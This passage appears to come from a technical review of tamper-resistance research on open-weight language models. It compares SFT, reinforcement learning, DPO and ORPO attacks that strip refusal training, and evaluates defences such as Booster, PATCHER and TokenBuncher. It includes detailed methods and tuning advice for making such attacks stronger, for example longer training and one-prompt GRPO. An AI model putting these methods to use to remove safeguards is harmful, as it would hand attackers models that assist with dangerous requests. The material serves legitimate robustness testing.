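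Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on each of three base models. Booster and three others left average harmfulness from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, but average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

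The team checked whether it had built the defences badly. Its version of Booster cut harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-2-7B under one LoRA attack, which would look excellent in a paper. The same implementation achieved almost nothing on newer models once the attacker could search. The base model changed along with the attack, so the search can't explain the whole difference, but the contrast is still a reason to be wary of tests that use a single attack. For RSN-Tune, the team found no benefit even with the original designers' code.

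Booster lowered harmfulness to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B against the deliberately weakened attack, but even this result didn't carry over well to Llama-3-8B. There, the same tuning lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41.

Forty trials do not find the true maximum score. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues let the search try more kinds of optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), but this did not improve the scores. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 lifted the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The main experiments all used 1,350 examples, so a larger dataset might have raised some of their scores.

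The comparison between attacks was also uneven. The team tuned SFT well but did not search for better settings for the embedding attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much computing time as a fine-tuning run. Instead, they used settings that had worked well in earlier research. This may partly explain the embedding attack's mild results, though nobody knows how much a search would have strengthened it. Anyone who adds RL or refusal ablation to the suite should give each attack a similar amount of tuning, measured in computing time if not in number of trials.

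### Training for longer

Training length deserves separate attention because an attacker needs no skill to increase it. Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of prolonged training. They applied each of six defences separately to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

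Their explanation for why resistance should fade starts from the loss functions. They sort fifteen defences into four types according to how each one represents the future attacker:

| How the defence represents the attacker | Examples | Where the protection may run out |
|---|---|---|
| A limited disturbance to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | When training moves the model beyond that limit |
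| Harmful information to scramble in the activations | RepNoise | When training rebuilds useful activations |
| A short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | When the real attack goes on for longer |
| A trained link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD | When training changes the weights enough to break the link |

For the first type, the defender minimises the worst alignment loss within a set $\Delta$ of allowed disturbances,

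$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low for a model that is both safe and useful. Nothing in this objective concerns weights outside $\Delta$, and nothing keeps the attacker inside it. The other types have similar limits. The defender has to choose the size of the region or the length of the rehearsal before release, and the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards.

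In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model with 0.528. The attack sometimes also restored general ability. On Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

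"More harmful than at release" is a lenient standard for calling a defence eroded, though, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. The defence VAA kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr-7B below 0.07 at every checkpoint, which most people would call a success, but the defended Zephyr began with a general ability of 0.425, against 0.664 without the defence. On Qwen3-8B, VAA caused the attack itself to damage ability, which dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on questions with four options. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. An attacker would have stopped before the end, so testing only the final model can understate the harm as well as overstate the model's usefulness.

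The evidence for the proposed explanation is less direct than the evidence for the failures. Zloczower and colleagues didn't measure when each model left the region its defence protected. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so those defences had barely delayed the attack. A single pass over the same 9,000 examples would have been enough to reveal the failure. The study also used one random seed per run, and its six defences didn't include TAR, SEAM or any defence of the RepNoise type. It is still unknown how the resistance of TAR and SEAM would change over an attack of this length.

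### Rehearsing a longer attack

If simulated attacks are too short, a defender could train against longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a defence called PATCHER. TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the defence, which takes a lot of compute when the attacks are long. PATCHER runs one long attack, records the resulting change in the weights, and reuses that change for many updates.

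If the attack takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{att}}$, the displacement is $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$. The defender then minimises

$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term trains the model to refuse even with the attack's displacement added to its weights, and the second keeps it refusing when nobody has tampered with it.

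The team also derived a bound on how far the gradient used in this training can stray from the one the defender really needs. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the length of the rehearsed attack, $T_{\text{test}}$ the length of the real one, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a small learning rate, the relative error $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

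$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, which reaches zero when the rehearsal is as long as the real attack. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack. The derivation also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the rehearsal, but a real attacker can change both.

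In the main experiment, the team fully fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Attack success on the AdvBench benchmark was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary refusal training. On two other sets of harmful prompts, the rates were 18.1% versus 38.8% and 26.5% versus 58.6%. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary refusal training here, although the team had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods' budget.

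Simulating longer attacks during training did help PATCHER. It gave no robust protection with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly as the number rose to 300, and gained less after that. It also kept its lead over the other methods when the real attack used the same data but ran for many more steps than the simulated one. So a defence doesn't necessarily fail as soon as an attack outlasts the one it trained on, which counts somewhat against the explanation by Zloczower and colleagues. The lead did shrink when the attacker had more data or data from a different source. After fine-tuning on the Toxic-DPO dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary refusal training.

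PATCHER then tests its own defence against attacks with changed settings. Switching the optimiser raised average attack success from about 21% to 44.9%, and using LoRA with a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. Success also exceeded 40% when the attack replaced the usual SFT loss with the DPO loss, training the model to prefer harmful answers over its own refusals. The model's probability of giving a safe answer fell sharply under this attack, but much less under the usual SFT loss. PATCHER concludes that the two losses push the weights in different directions and that a defence may need to rehearse both.

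The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. In the headline results, judged by Qwen3-Max, average attack success was 59% lower with PATCHER than with ordinary refusal training. The designers also had four other language models grade the results of the main attack. PATCHER still ranked first with all four, but the reduction was only 22 to 27%. Rehearsing stronger attacks looks like a real improvement, though probably a smaller one than the main results suggest.

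### Signs that the attack was too weak

A tester can often tell from the results of an SFT test that the attack was too weak. The basic check is to run the same attack on the undefended model. If that model also keeps most of its refusals, the attack was too weak, and its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

Fine-tuning settings that work on the undefended model may still fail on the defended one for a trivial reason, as happened with TAR's unstable first steps. The tester therefore has to search for settings again on each defended model, and should look at the training curves as well as the final scores.

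| What the tester sees | Likely problem | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness is still rising when training stops | The attack was too short | Keep doubling the number of steps until the score levels off |
| The best settings lie at the edge of the range searched, or the last trials are still setting records | The search was too narrow or too short | Widen the range and add trials |
| Runs that differ only in the random seed give very different scores | One run may have failed by chance | Add runs and report the worst |
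| The loss on harmful answers jumps early on or never falls | Training broke down | Make training stable before crediting the defence |
| The loss falls but the model still refuses the test prompts | The training and test prompts may have different formats | Test with several reasonable formats |
| Harmless data restores as much harmful behaviour as harmful data | The harmful attack was badly tuned | Tune it again, and keep the harmless attack in the test |
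| A larger budget produces less harm than a smaller one | The search missed better settings, or training went past its most harmful point | Search again and keep the best checkpoint |

The advice to double the number of steps comes from a 2019 guide to testing adversarial robustness by Carlini and colleagues. Zloczower and colleagues apply it to fine-tuning. The guide points out that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The last row follows from the definition of the worst case. An attacker with more steps can always stop early, so allowing more steps can't actually lower the greatest harm the attacker can cause.

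Tests of self-destruction defences also need to include mild attacks. Large training steps may wreck the model's general ability, and the result then fails the utility constraint, which counts in the defence's favour. In SEAM's test on unfamiliar categories of harm, only the mildest attack succeeded, so a search limited to aggressive settings would have missed it.

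## How reinforcement learning removes refusals, and how it compares with supervised fine-tuning

An attacker who uses reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need to supply harmful answers as training data, because the model writes its own. Several studies report that RL removes refusals more completely than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and damages the model's abilities less. RL clearly works, but its advantage over SFT is harder to measure, because the studies often used SFT training answers in a style unfamiliar to the model, or tuned SFT less carefully than RL.

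### Sample, score, compare, update

In an RL attack, the model samples several answers to a harmful prompt. A reward model, usually a classifier or another language model, gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The algorithm compares the scores and updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round samples from the updated model, so the training data changes as the attack goes on.

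Most of the attacks below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. Some older algorithms train a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO does without one and compares each answer with the others in its group, meaning the other answers to the same prompt. If the model samples $K$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

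$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives three refusals and one harmful answer, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each refusal gets an advantage of about −0.58, and the harmful answer gets +1.73. Leaving out some limits on the size of each step, the update follows

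$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

which raises the probability of every token in the harmful answer and lowers the probability of every token in the refusals.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero because each reward equals the mean. The model therefore learns nothing from four identical refusals or four equally harmful answers.

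If a model always refused in the same way, this attack would have nothing to reinforce, but few models are that consistent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 5.75% of StrongREJECT prompts before any attack. If that rate held for every prompt, about a fifth of all groups of four answers would contain at least one harmful answer.

Rewards don't have to be all or nothing. Rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the reward model scores a weak refusal slightly above a firm one, training can start to weaken refusals before the model has written any harmful answers.

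### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT follows the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is an answer from the attacker's dataset. This is the same expression as in RL, but with a constant weight of 1 and a fixed answer that the model didn't write. That answer may differ from the model's usual writing in length, layout and tone, and SFT trains the model to copy these features as well as the compliance. RL can reinforce only answers the model has produced, so most of the wording is already likely and needs little change.

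*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each attack moved the model's predictions from those of the original model. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was 0.18 on harmful prompts and 0.13 on ordinary tasks after an SFT attack, and 0.03 and 0.02 after an RL attack. The RL attack did not use the penalty that many RL set-ups add to limit this divergence, so the training itself must have kept the change small.

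A model can stop refusing almost entirely while its predictions barely change, because whether it refuses depends heavily on its first few words, and these figures are probably averages over whole answers. Once the model has begun to comply, it can continue much as the original model would have.

But RL can also badly damage a model's performance on ordinary tasks. With a learning rate five times higher, the RL attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about as harmful as before, but accuracy on three ordinary tasks ended at 54.9% instead of 80.9%. At ten times the original rate, the attack worked quickly, but the model then collapsed to zero accuracy and gave no successful harmful answers.

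### Results on undefended models

Feng and colleagues attacked three ordinary chat models using prompts from BeaverTails. Their SFT attack trained the models to imitate the dataset's harmful answers, at three learning rates. Their RL attack used GRPO with a reward from a classifier instead of those answers. Both attacks took roughly the same time on the same hardware. The table gives the harmful score on StrongREJECT, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The harmful score here is the percentage of answers that a moderation model classified as unsafe.

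| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 / 81.0 | 5.8 / 89.4 | 20.1 / 73.0 |
| SFT, lowest learning rate | 32.9 / 74.8 | 30.0 / 87.6 | 69.0 / 74.2 |
| SFT, middle learning rate | 65.2 / 36.4 | 65.5 / 33.2 | 64.9 / 70.4 |
| SFT, highest learning rate | 64.5 / 40.0 | 68.1 / 49.4 | 70.9 / 43.2 |
| RL | 72.5 / 78.8 | 78.6 / 89.2 | 83.7 / 75.0 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT at the middle learning rate raised the harmful score to 65.5% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 33.2%. RL raised the score to 78.6% and left accuracy at 89.2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that SFT involves a strict trade-off between harmfulness and ability, and that RL avoids it. They report the same pattern when the attacks train a small LoRA add-on instead of the whole model.

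The gap in harmfulness between RL and SFT depends on the benchmark. On HarmBench, SFT at the highest learning rate reached 44.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, and RL reached 45.0%. RL's advantage there was almost entirely that it better preserved the model's ability.

Liu and colleagues used far fewer prompts. They ran GRPO on 64 harmful prompts, with another language model scoring the answers, and compared this with SFT on the same prompts paired with answers from an uncensored model. GPT-4o-mini then rated each attacked model's answers from 1 to 5 on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table's success rates are averages over the two benchmarks, and its accuracy figures are averages over GSM8K and two text-classification tasks.

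| Model | Success, SFT | Success, RL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.5% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.7% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

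RL had a higher success rate than SFT on all five models, by 4 to 15 points. The evidence that RL preserves more ability is weaker. SFT clearly did more damage to the two Llama chat models, but on the other three, accuracy after the two attacks differed by no more than a percentage point. On open-ended conversation, SFT scored slightly higher than RL on three of the five models.

RL reached 89.1% on Llama-3-8B with ten prompts and 98.2% with 314, but these prompt counts understate how much information the attack used. When RL and SFT were each given 64 prompts, the reward model scored tens of thousands of newly written answers over the whole RL run, while SFT trained repeatedly on the same 64 answers.

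Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the attacked Llama model by reversing the reward, so that refusals scored highest. The success rate of harmful prompts barely fell, from 96.9% to 96.5%, while the conversation score dropped from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. The same reversed reward worked very well on the DeepSeek model, which had never had dedicated safety training, and reduced harmful answers from 29.1% to 0.4%. Liu and colleagues see this as a fundamental asymmetry between breaking alignment and restoring it.

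The advantage formula suggests a simpler explanation. The DeepSeek model gave a mixture of answers, so its groups usually contained a better answer to reinforce. The attacked Llama model almost always complied, so most of its groups would have contained no refusal at all. The formula would still have turned any small remaining differences in score into full-sized advantages, which could explain why training damaged the model without making it safer. If this is right, a few supervised examples of refusals might have started the repair, but the experiment didn't include that step.

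### Removing refusals with one prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) reduced the number of training prompts to one. They attacked 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with a variant of GRPO. One version of the attack trained on prompts from AdvBench, and the other on a single, fairly mild request for misinformation. A language model scored the answers in both.

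Training on that one prompt weakened refusals on very different subjects. On Sorry-Bench, where the results cover 44 categories of questionable request, the attack raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 13% of prompts to 93%, with at least 60% in every category. The team also repeatedly halved the AdvBench training set on three of the models, and the attack remained effective down to one prompt. This fits the view that refusal training adds a general behaviour on top of knowledge the model keeps, since one prompt about misinformation can hardly have taught it anything about weapons or fraud.

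A parallel experiment on an image generator supports the same conclusion. Training it on sexual prompts raised the rate of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. The team suggests that the model may have lacked some of the harmful concepts to begin with, in which case removing its safeguards would not be enough to make it produce them.

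Russinovich and colleagues score each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability that the model keeps. RL averaged 81% with many prompts and 79% with one. Publicly available "abliterated" models, with their refusal direction removed, averaged 69%. TwinBreak, which prunes weights linked to safety, averaged 58% on the models it could run on.

The study doesn't compare RL with SFT, so it can't show whether RL works better. RL's lead over abliteration also depends heavily on one family of models. Two of the four abliterated Ministral models scored about 24% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, so whoever modified them had broken them.
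Leaving out all four and recalculating the averages from the paper's detailed results gives the abliterated models a score of about 80%, level with one-prompt RL and only a few points behind RL with more prompts.

One-prompt RL also made some models less capable, which is only partly visible in the averages. It reduced a distilled DeepSeek model's instruction-following score from 58.6 to 25.0, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.1% to 70.6%. RL with more prompts mostly avoided such losses.

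### Preference-based tuning as an attack

Preference methods fall between SFT and RL. As in SFT, the answers are fixed in advance, but they come in pairs. An attacker can take the pairs that a developer would use for safety training and swap the labels so that the harmful answer is preferred.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two preference methods, DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), with four kinds of SFT on four chat models. All four kinds of SFT trained small sets of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged. The team had up to 390 harmful questions in 13 categories for the attack and tested each model on 1,900 others. Three language models voted on whether each answer was unsafe.

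ORPO was the most effective attack overall, and the only one of the six that worked well on Gemma-2-9B. It lowered average general ability only slightly, from 74.7 to 73.6. LoRA needed the least data. Thirteen examples, one per category, seriously weakened three of the four models.

ORPO's loss combines the ordinary SFT loss on the harmful answer with a preference term that makes the refusal less likely, so its success doesn't show that preferences work better than imitation. DPO, which has only the preference term, did much worse, although Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about how badly. They rank it alongside LoRA in one place and call it largely ineffective in another. Liu and colleagues also found it weak, with a success rate of 42.4% on Llama-3-8B compared with 84.3% for SFT. Their DPO model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. DPO's loss falls whenever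 the harmful answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal, which can happen without the model learning to write a good harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues did not test RL that samples new answers, because of the cost. Russinovich and colleagues did, using GRPO on the same Gemma model, and raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.6% to 97.3%. RL therefore appears to have succeeded where SFT failed, but the SFT was fairly limited, with no full fine-tuning and only a few hundred examples, so a stronger version might have worked as well.

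### How much of RL's lead is real

The two direct comparisons of RL with SFT changed more than the algorithm, because in both, SFT trained the model to imitate answers from another source. Feng and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset older than the models under attack. Liu and colleagues took theirs from an uncensored version of Gemma 3, although none of their targets was a Gemma model. If the training answers are brief or vague, SFT teaches the model to answer the same way, and a judge will rate it as less harmful. Liu and colleagues noticed that their SFT models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, which could have come from refusal training or from the answers the models imitated.

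The style of the data may also explain why GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.4% to 33.2%. After the same attack, the model still solved 61.0% of the problems in MATH, a much harder set, compared with 70.4% before. A model that had lost the ability to reason would not do almost twice as well on the harder problems. When Feng and colleagues raised the learning rate further, GSM8K accuracy was higher, at 49.4%. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern in the HarmRLVR experiments, where SFT cut GSM8K accuracy from 81.3% to 51.6% but accuracy on a sample of MATH problems only from 29.4% to 28.4%.

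SFT probably changed how these models present their answers. For example, they might have stopped writing out the steps or given the result in a form that the scoring software missed. Some of the loss looks real, since the Qwen model also fell from 57.2% to 49.6% on MMLU-Pro. But GSM8K alone isn't a reliable measure of how much ability an attack has destroyed.

SFT doesn't always damage a model this much. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LoRA reduced average ability from 74.7 to 68.5, but a related method, AdaLoRA, left it at 74.0 and was in the same tier for harmfulness. On Ministral-8B, one of Feng and colleagues' SFT attacks reached 69.0% on StrongREJECT with no loss on GSM8K, although MMLU-Pro fell by four points. RL still scored higher on that model, at 83.7%, but SFT's trade-off between harmfulness and ability was much milder than on the Qwen models.

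Feng and colleagues tested SFT at only three learning rates, which is few for a method so sensitive to the learning rate. For the Qwen models, the lowest rate had too little effect, and the next one, ten times higher, did a lot of damage. The best compromise may lie between those two rates, in a range they didn't test.

The two attacks also differed in training length. The main text describes the training data as the same for both, but the details list 4,000 prompts for RL and 15,000 prompt–answer pairs for SFT. SFT went through its pairs twice and updated the weights almost 1,900 times, while RL needed fewer than 100 steps to remove most of the models' refusals. Some of the extra damage from SFT may come from training for too long.

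Liu and colleagues found that the success of SFT depends heavily on when training stops. At their chosen learning rate, SFT on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 9.8% of AdvBench prompts after four passes through the data, 87.3% after eight and 74.2% after twenty.

HarmRLVR has the fairer comparison in terms of the number of settings. Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT and several training lengths, and for both attacks they kept the most harmful version of each model. RL still came out ahead, which is the best evidence that its lead isn't just a result of poorly tuned SFT.

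Even so, the paper tuned RL more thoroughly than SFT. It varied RL's reward model, loss and number of samples per prompt, and adapted the attack to Qwen3-8B, the most resistant model. On that model, taking four times as many samples raised the success rate from 84.0% to 94.1%. SFT had reached 89.7%, so RL would have scored lower than SFT without this extra tuning. The paper did not make a similar effort to find better answers for SFT to imitate. The SFT search was also rather noisy. The final SFT run on Llama-3-8B trained for longer than runs that had been marked as overfitted, yet it produced a more harmful model than any run in the search.

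Counting an attack as successful only if the judge rates the answer 5 out of 5 for harmfulness can make a small difference look large. On Llama-3-8B, the average rating was 4.81 after SFT and 4.96 after RL, but the success rates were 84.3% and 96.9%. The SFT answers rated below 5 must have averaged about 3.8, so most of them can't have been refusals, which score 1. The judge rated them as harmful but incomplete or hedged. The gap in success rates may matter to an attacker who needs full instructions, but it doesn't show that SFT left many refusals in place.

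The training reward and the final judge also used essentially the same scoring criteria, although different language models applied them. RL therefore trained the model directly on the criteria later used to evaluate it, an advantage SFT lacked. Liu and colleagues compared 50 of the judge's ratings with human ratings and found strong agreement, but the human raters used the same criteria, so the check can't rule out this advantage.

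In the other comparison, the main judge came from the project that produced BeaverTails, and the SFT models were trained on BeaverTails answers. This overlap probably favoured SFT, if it favoured either attack, because the SFT models' answers would resemble those the judge was trained to flag. RL could have benefited if its reward classifier and the judge shared some biases. Feng and colleagues reduced this concern by using a second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, which also rated the RL models as more harmful than the SFT models on both benchmarks. So the choice of judge probably affects the size of the gap more than its direction.

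Thoroughly tuned SFT attacks leave RL little room to do better. TamperBench's attacks, most of which use SFT, brought undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to at least 0.86 on the StrongREJECT scale. In GRP-Obliteration, RL with many prompts scored 0.70 on Qwen3-8B and 0.65 on Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the same benchmark. The set-ups differ too much for these scores to rank the attacks, but they make it unlikely that SFT can reach only low scores on undefended models.

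A cleaner experiment would run SFT on harmful answers in the target model's own style, such as answers sampled from a copy whose refusals RL had already removed. This would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the training text. The two algorithms are more similar than they seem, because the loss that Russinovich and colleagues used reinforces only answers with a positive advantage. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, it amounts to SFT on the model's own better-scoring answers, with more weight on the best. If SFT on such answers matched RL, the main benefit of RL would be that it produces good training data automatically, which would still be useful to an attacker.

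On present evidence, RL removes refusals at least as well as ordinary SFT on most undefended models and often damages their abilities less, but published results probably overstate both advantages. The ranking may also change once a model has a defence. For example, DPO was much weaker than SFT on an undefended Llama model but more effective than SFT against PATCHER, a defence that was trained against only the SFT loss. A tester therefore can't leave out RL just because well-tuned SFT works equally well on the undefended model.

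## Testing defended models with reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to attack models protected by four of the earlier defences, and all four defences lost most of their effect. It is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would have failed against the same defended models, because the team reported no SFT test of them. Newer defences built to resist RL have done much better, but so far only in tests by their own designers.

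### Four earlier defences under four RL algorithms

The team applied RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM to three chat models, using each method's default settings, and attacked every defended model with four RL algorithms (GRPO, RLOO, PPO and REINFORCE++). RLOO resembles GRPO, but measures each reward against the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. PPO trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. REINFORCE++ samples one answer per prompt and compares rewards across the whole batch. The table gives the harmful score (the percentage of unsafe answers) on StrongREJECT for Qwen2.5-7B.

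| Defence | Before attack | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 85.0 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 76.7 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 70.9 | 57.2 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 61.7 |

Booster did best of the defences under GRPO, at 57.2%, but an attacker can pick whichever algorithm works best, so the highest score in each row matters most. Booster's highest was 70.9%, under PPO. A tester who ran only RLOO would have measured 46.0% and thought the defence much stronger than it was. RepNoise's highest score, 85.0%, is above any score the undefended model reached. According to Feng and colleagues, the protection was gone within 50 training steps, though Booster's final scores suggest some of it lasted.

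The share of unsafe answers isn't a fair measure for SEAM and CTRAP, which are designed to make harmful training break the model. The team also had Llama-3.1-70B rate how useful each answer would be to an attacker, from 0 to 10. After GRPO, the SEAM model averaged 9.3 on StrongREJECT and the undefended model 9.0, so SEAM had not made the answers less useful. The CTRAP model averaged 6.4, and one of its published answers contained the word "error" where other words belonged. CTRAP trains a model to collapse into repeating a token like this, so the defence may have partly worked.

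Feng and colleagues also built a harder test, WMDP-evil, by rewriting multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity so that each stated a malicious purpose. Before any attack, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B got 15% right, which is below chance, presumably because it refused many of the questions. After GRPO, it got 65% right, and the models defended with SEAM and CTRAP each got about 53%. These defences would therefore have reduced an attacker's accuracy by only about 12 percentage points.

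### Why rehearsing SFT may not prepare a model for RL

All four defences train with harmful answers from a fixed dataset. Raising the loss on those answers may have little effect on harmful answers in the model's own wording, which are the ones RL reinforces. RL also lowers the probability of refusals directly, whereas SFT lowers it only by raising the probability of something else. SEAM's trap covers SFT updates on harmful pairs but not RL updates, which may move the weights in another direction.

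The size of the change may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that RL shifted an undefended model's predictions much less than SFT did, so an RL attack might finish before the model has changed enough to trigger a trap. Feng and colleagues' more general explanation is that SFT moves steadily towards fixed answers while RL is harder to predict. They didn't measure gradients or how far the weights moved, so all these explanations remain untested for the defended models.

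Perfect refusal before the attack didn't protect a model either. The CTRAP and Booster versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave no unsafe answers to the StrongREJECT prompts, but RL still had responses to reinforce. The attack used different prompts, and the models may have answered some of them. The reward was also continuous, so a weak refusal could score higher than a firm one.

### The missing SFT comparison

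The favourable SFT results for RepNoise, Booster and SEAM come mainly from their designers' tests on Llama-2 models. Feng and colleagues used newer models for their RL tests, so differences between the two sets of results may reflect the change of model as well as the change of attack.

Some of these defences would probably have failed against strong SFT as well. Zloczower and colleagues weakened six defences, including Booster and CTRAP, by running SFT for longer. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, an SFT attack with a changed learning rate had success rates of 76% to 93% against Booster.

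The defended models also appeared to have lost ability before any attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, SEAM cut accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 89.4% to 36.4%, although it had barely lowered general ability in its designers' own tests. CTRAP cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 57.2% to 27.6%. Default settings chosen for one model may not suit another. Feng and colleagues also describe SEAM as flattening the loss around the model, but its designers don't describe its central mechanism, opposed gradients, that way. A better-tuned SEAM might have resisted RL more successfully.

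Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by the group behind RepNoise in which defences that stop SFT often failed against RL, though Feng and colleagues call its experiments preliminary. A cleaner test would use well-tuned SFT and well-tuned RL to attack identical copies of each defended model and of the undefended model. If SFT also broke the defence, the RL result would add little. If only RL broke it, that would be good evidence that the defence depended on facing the attack used in its training.

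### TokenBuncher: leaving RL little to choose from

Feng and colleagues designed their own defence, TokenBuncher, specifically against RL. RL trains a model by favouring some of its answers over others, so it works only if the answers vary. TokenBuncher trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with almost the same refusal every time.

The defence measures variety by entropy. For the next token, this is

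$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

The team first tried lowering entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts. This reduced the harmful score after GRPO from 78.6% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the model still gave varied answers to some unfamiliar prompts, which RL could exploit. TokenBuncher therefore uses RL for the defence as well. The model samples answers to harmful prompts and gets a higher reward for lower entropy. This training exposes unusual answers that the direct method missed. On harmless prompts, the reward favours predictions close to the original model's.

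A mathematical bound supports the idea. Let $J$ be what the attacker tries to maximise, namely the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's answers and $C$ depends mainly on the largest possible reward and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. In plain words, the less the answers vary, the smaller the largest possible gradient. Cutting entropy by a factor of 100 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 10.

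The proof relies on the probability that two answers sampled for the same prompt differ, which is $1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. This probability never exceeds the entropy. If the answers never differ, the gradient is zero whatever the reward, even for an algorithm such as REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across prompts.

The bound is a limited guarantee. It assumes that the attacked model is still close to the reference model, and it helps only on prompts where entropy is low. An attacker might raise the entropy before or during the attack. The bound also limits the gradient, not the resulting change in the weights. AdamW, the optimiser in these attacks, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

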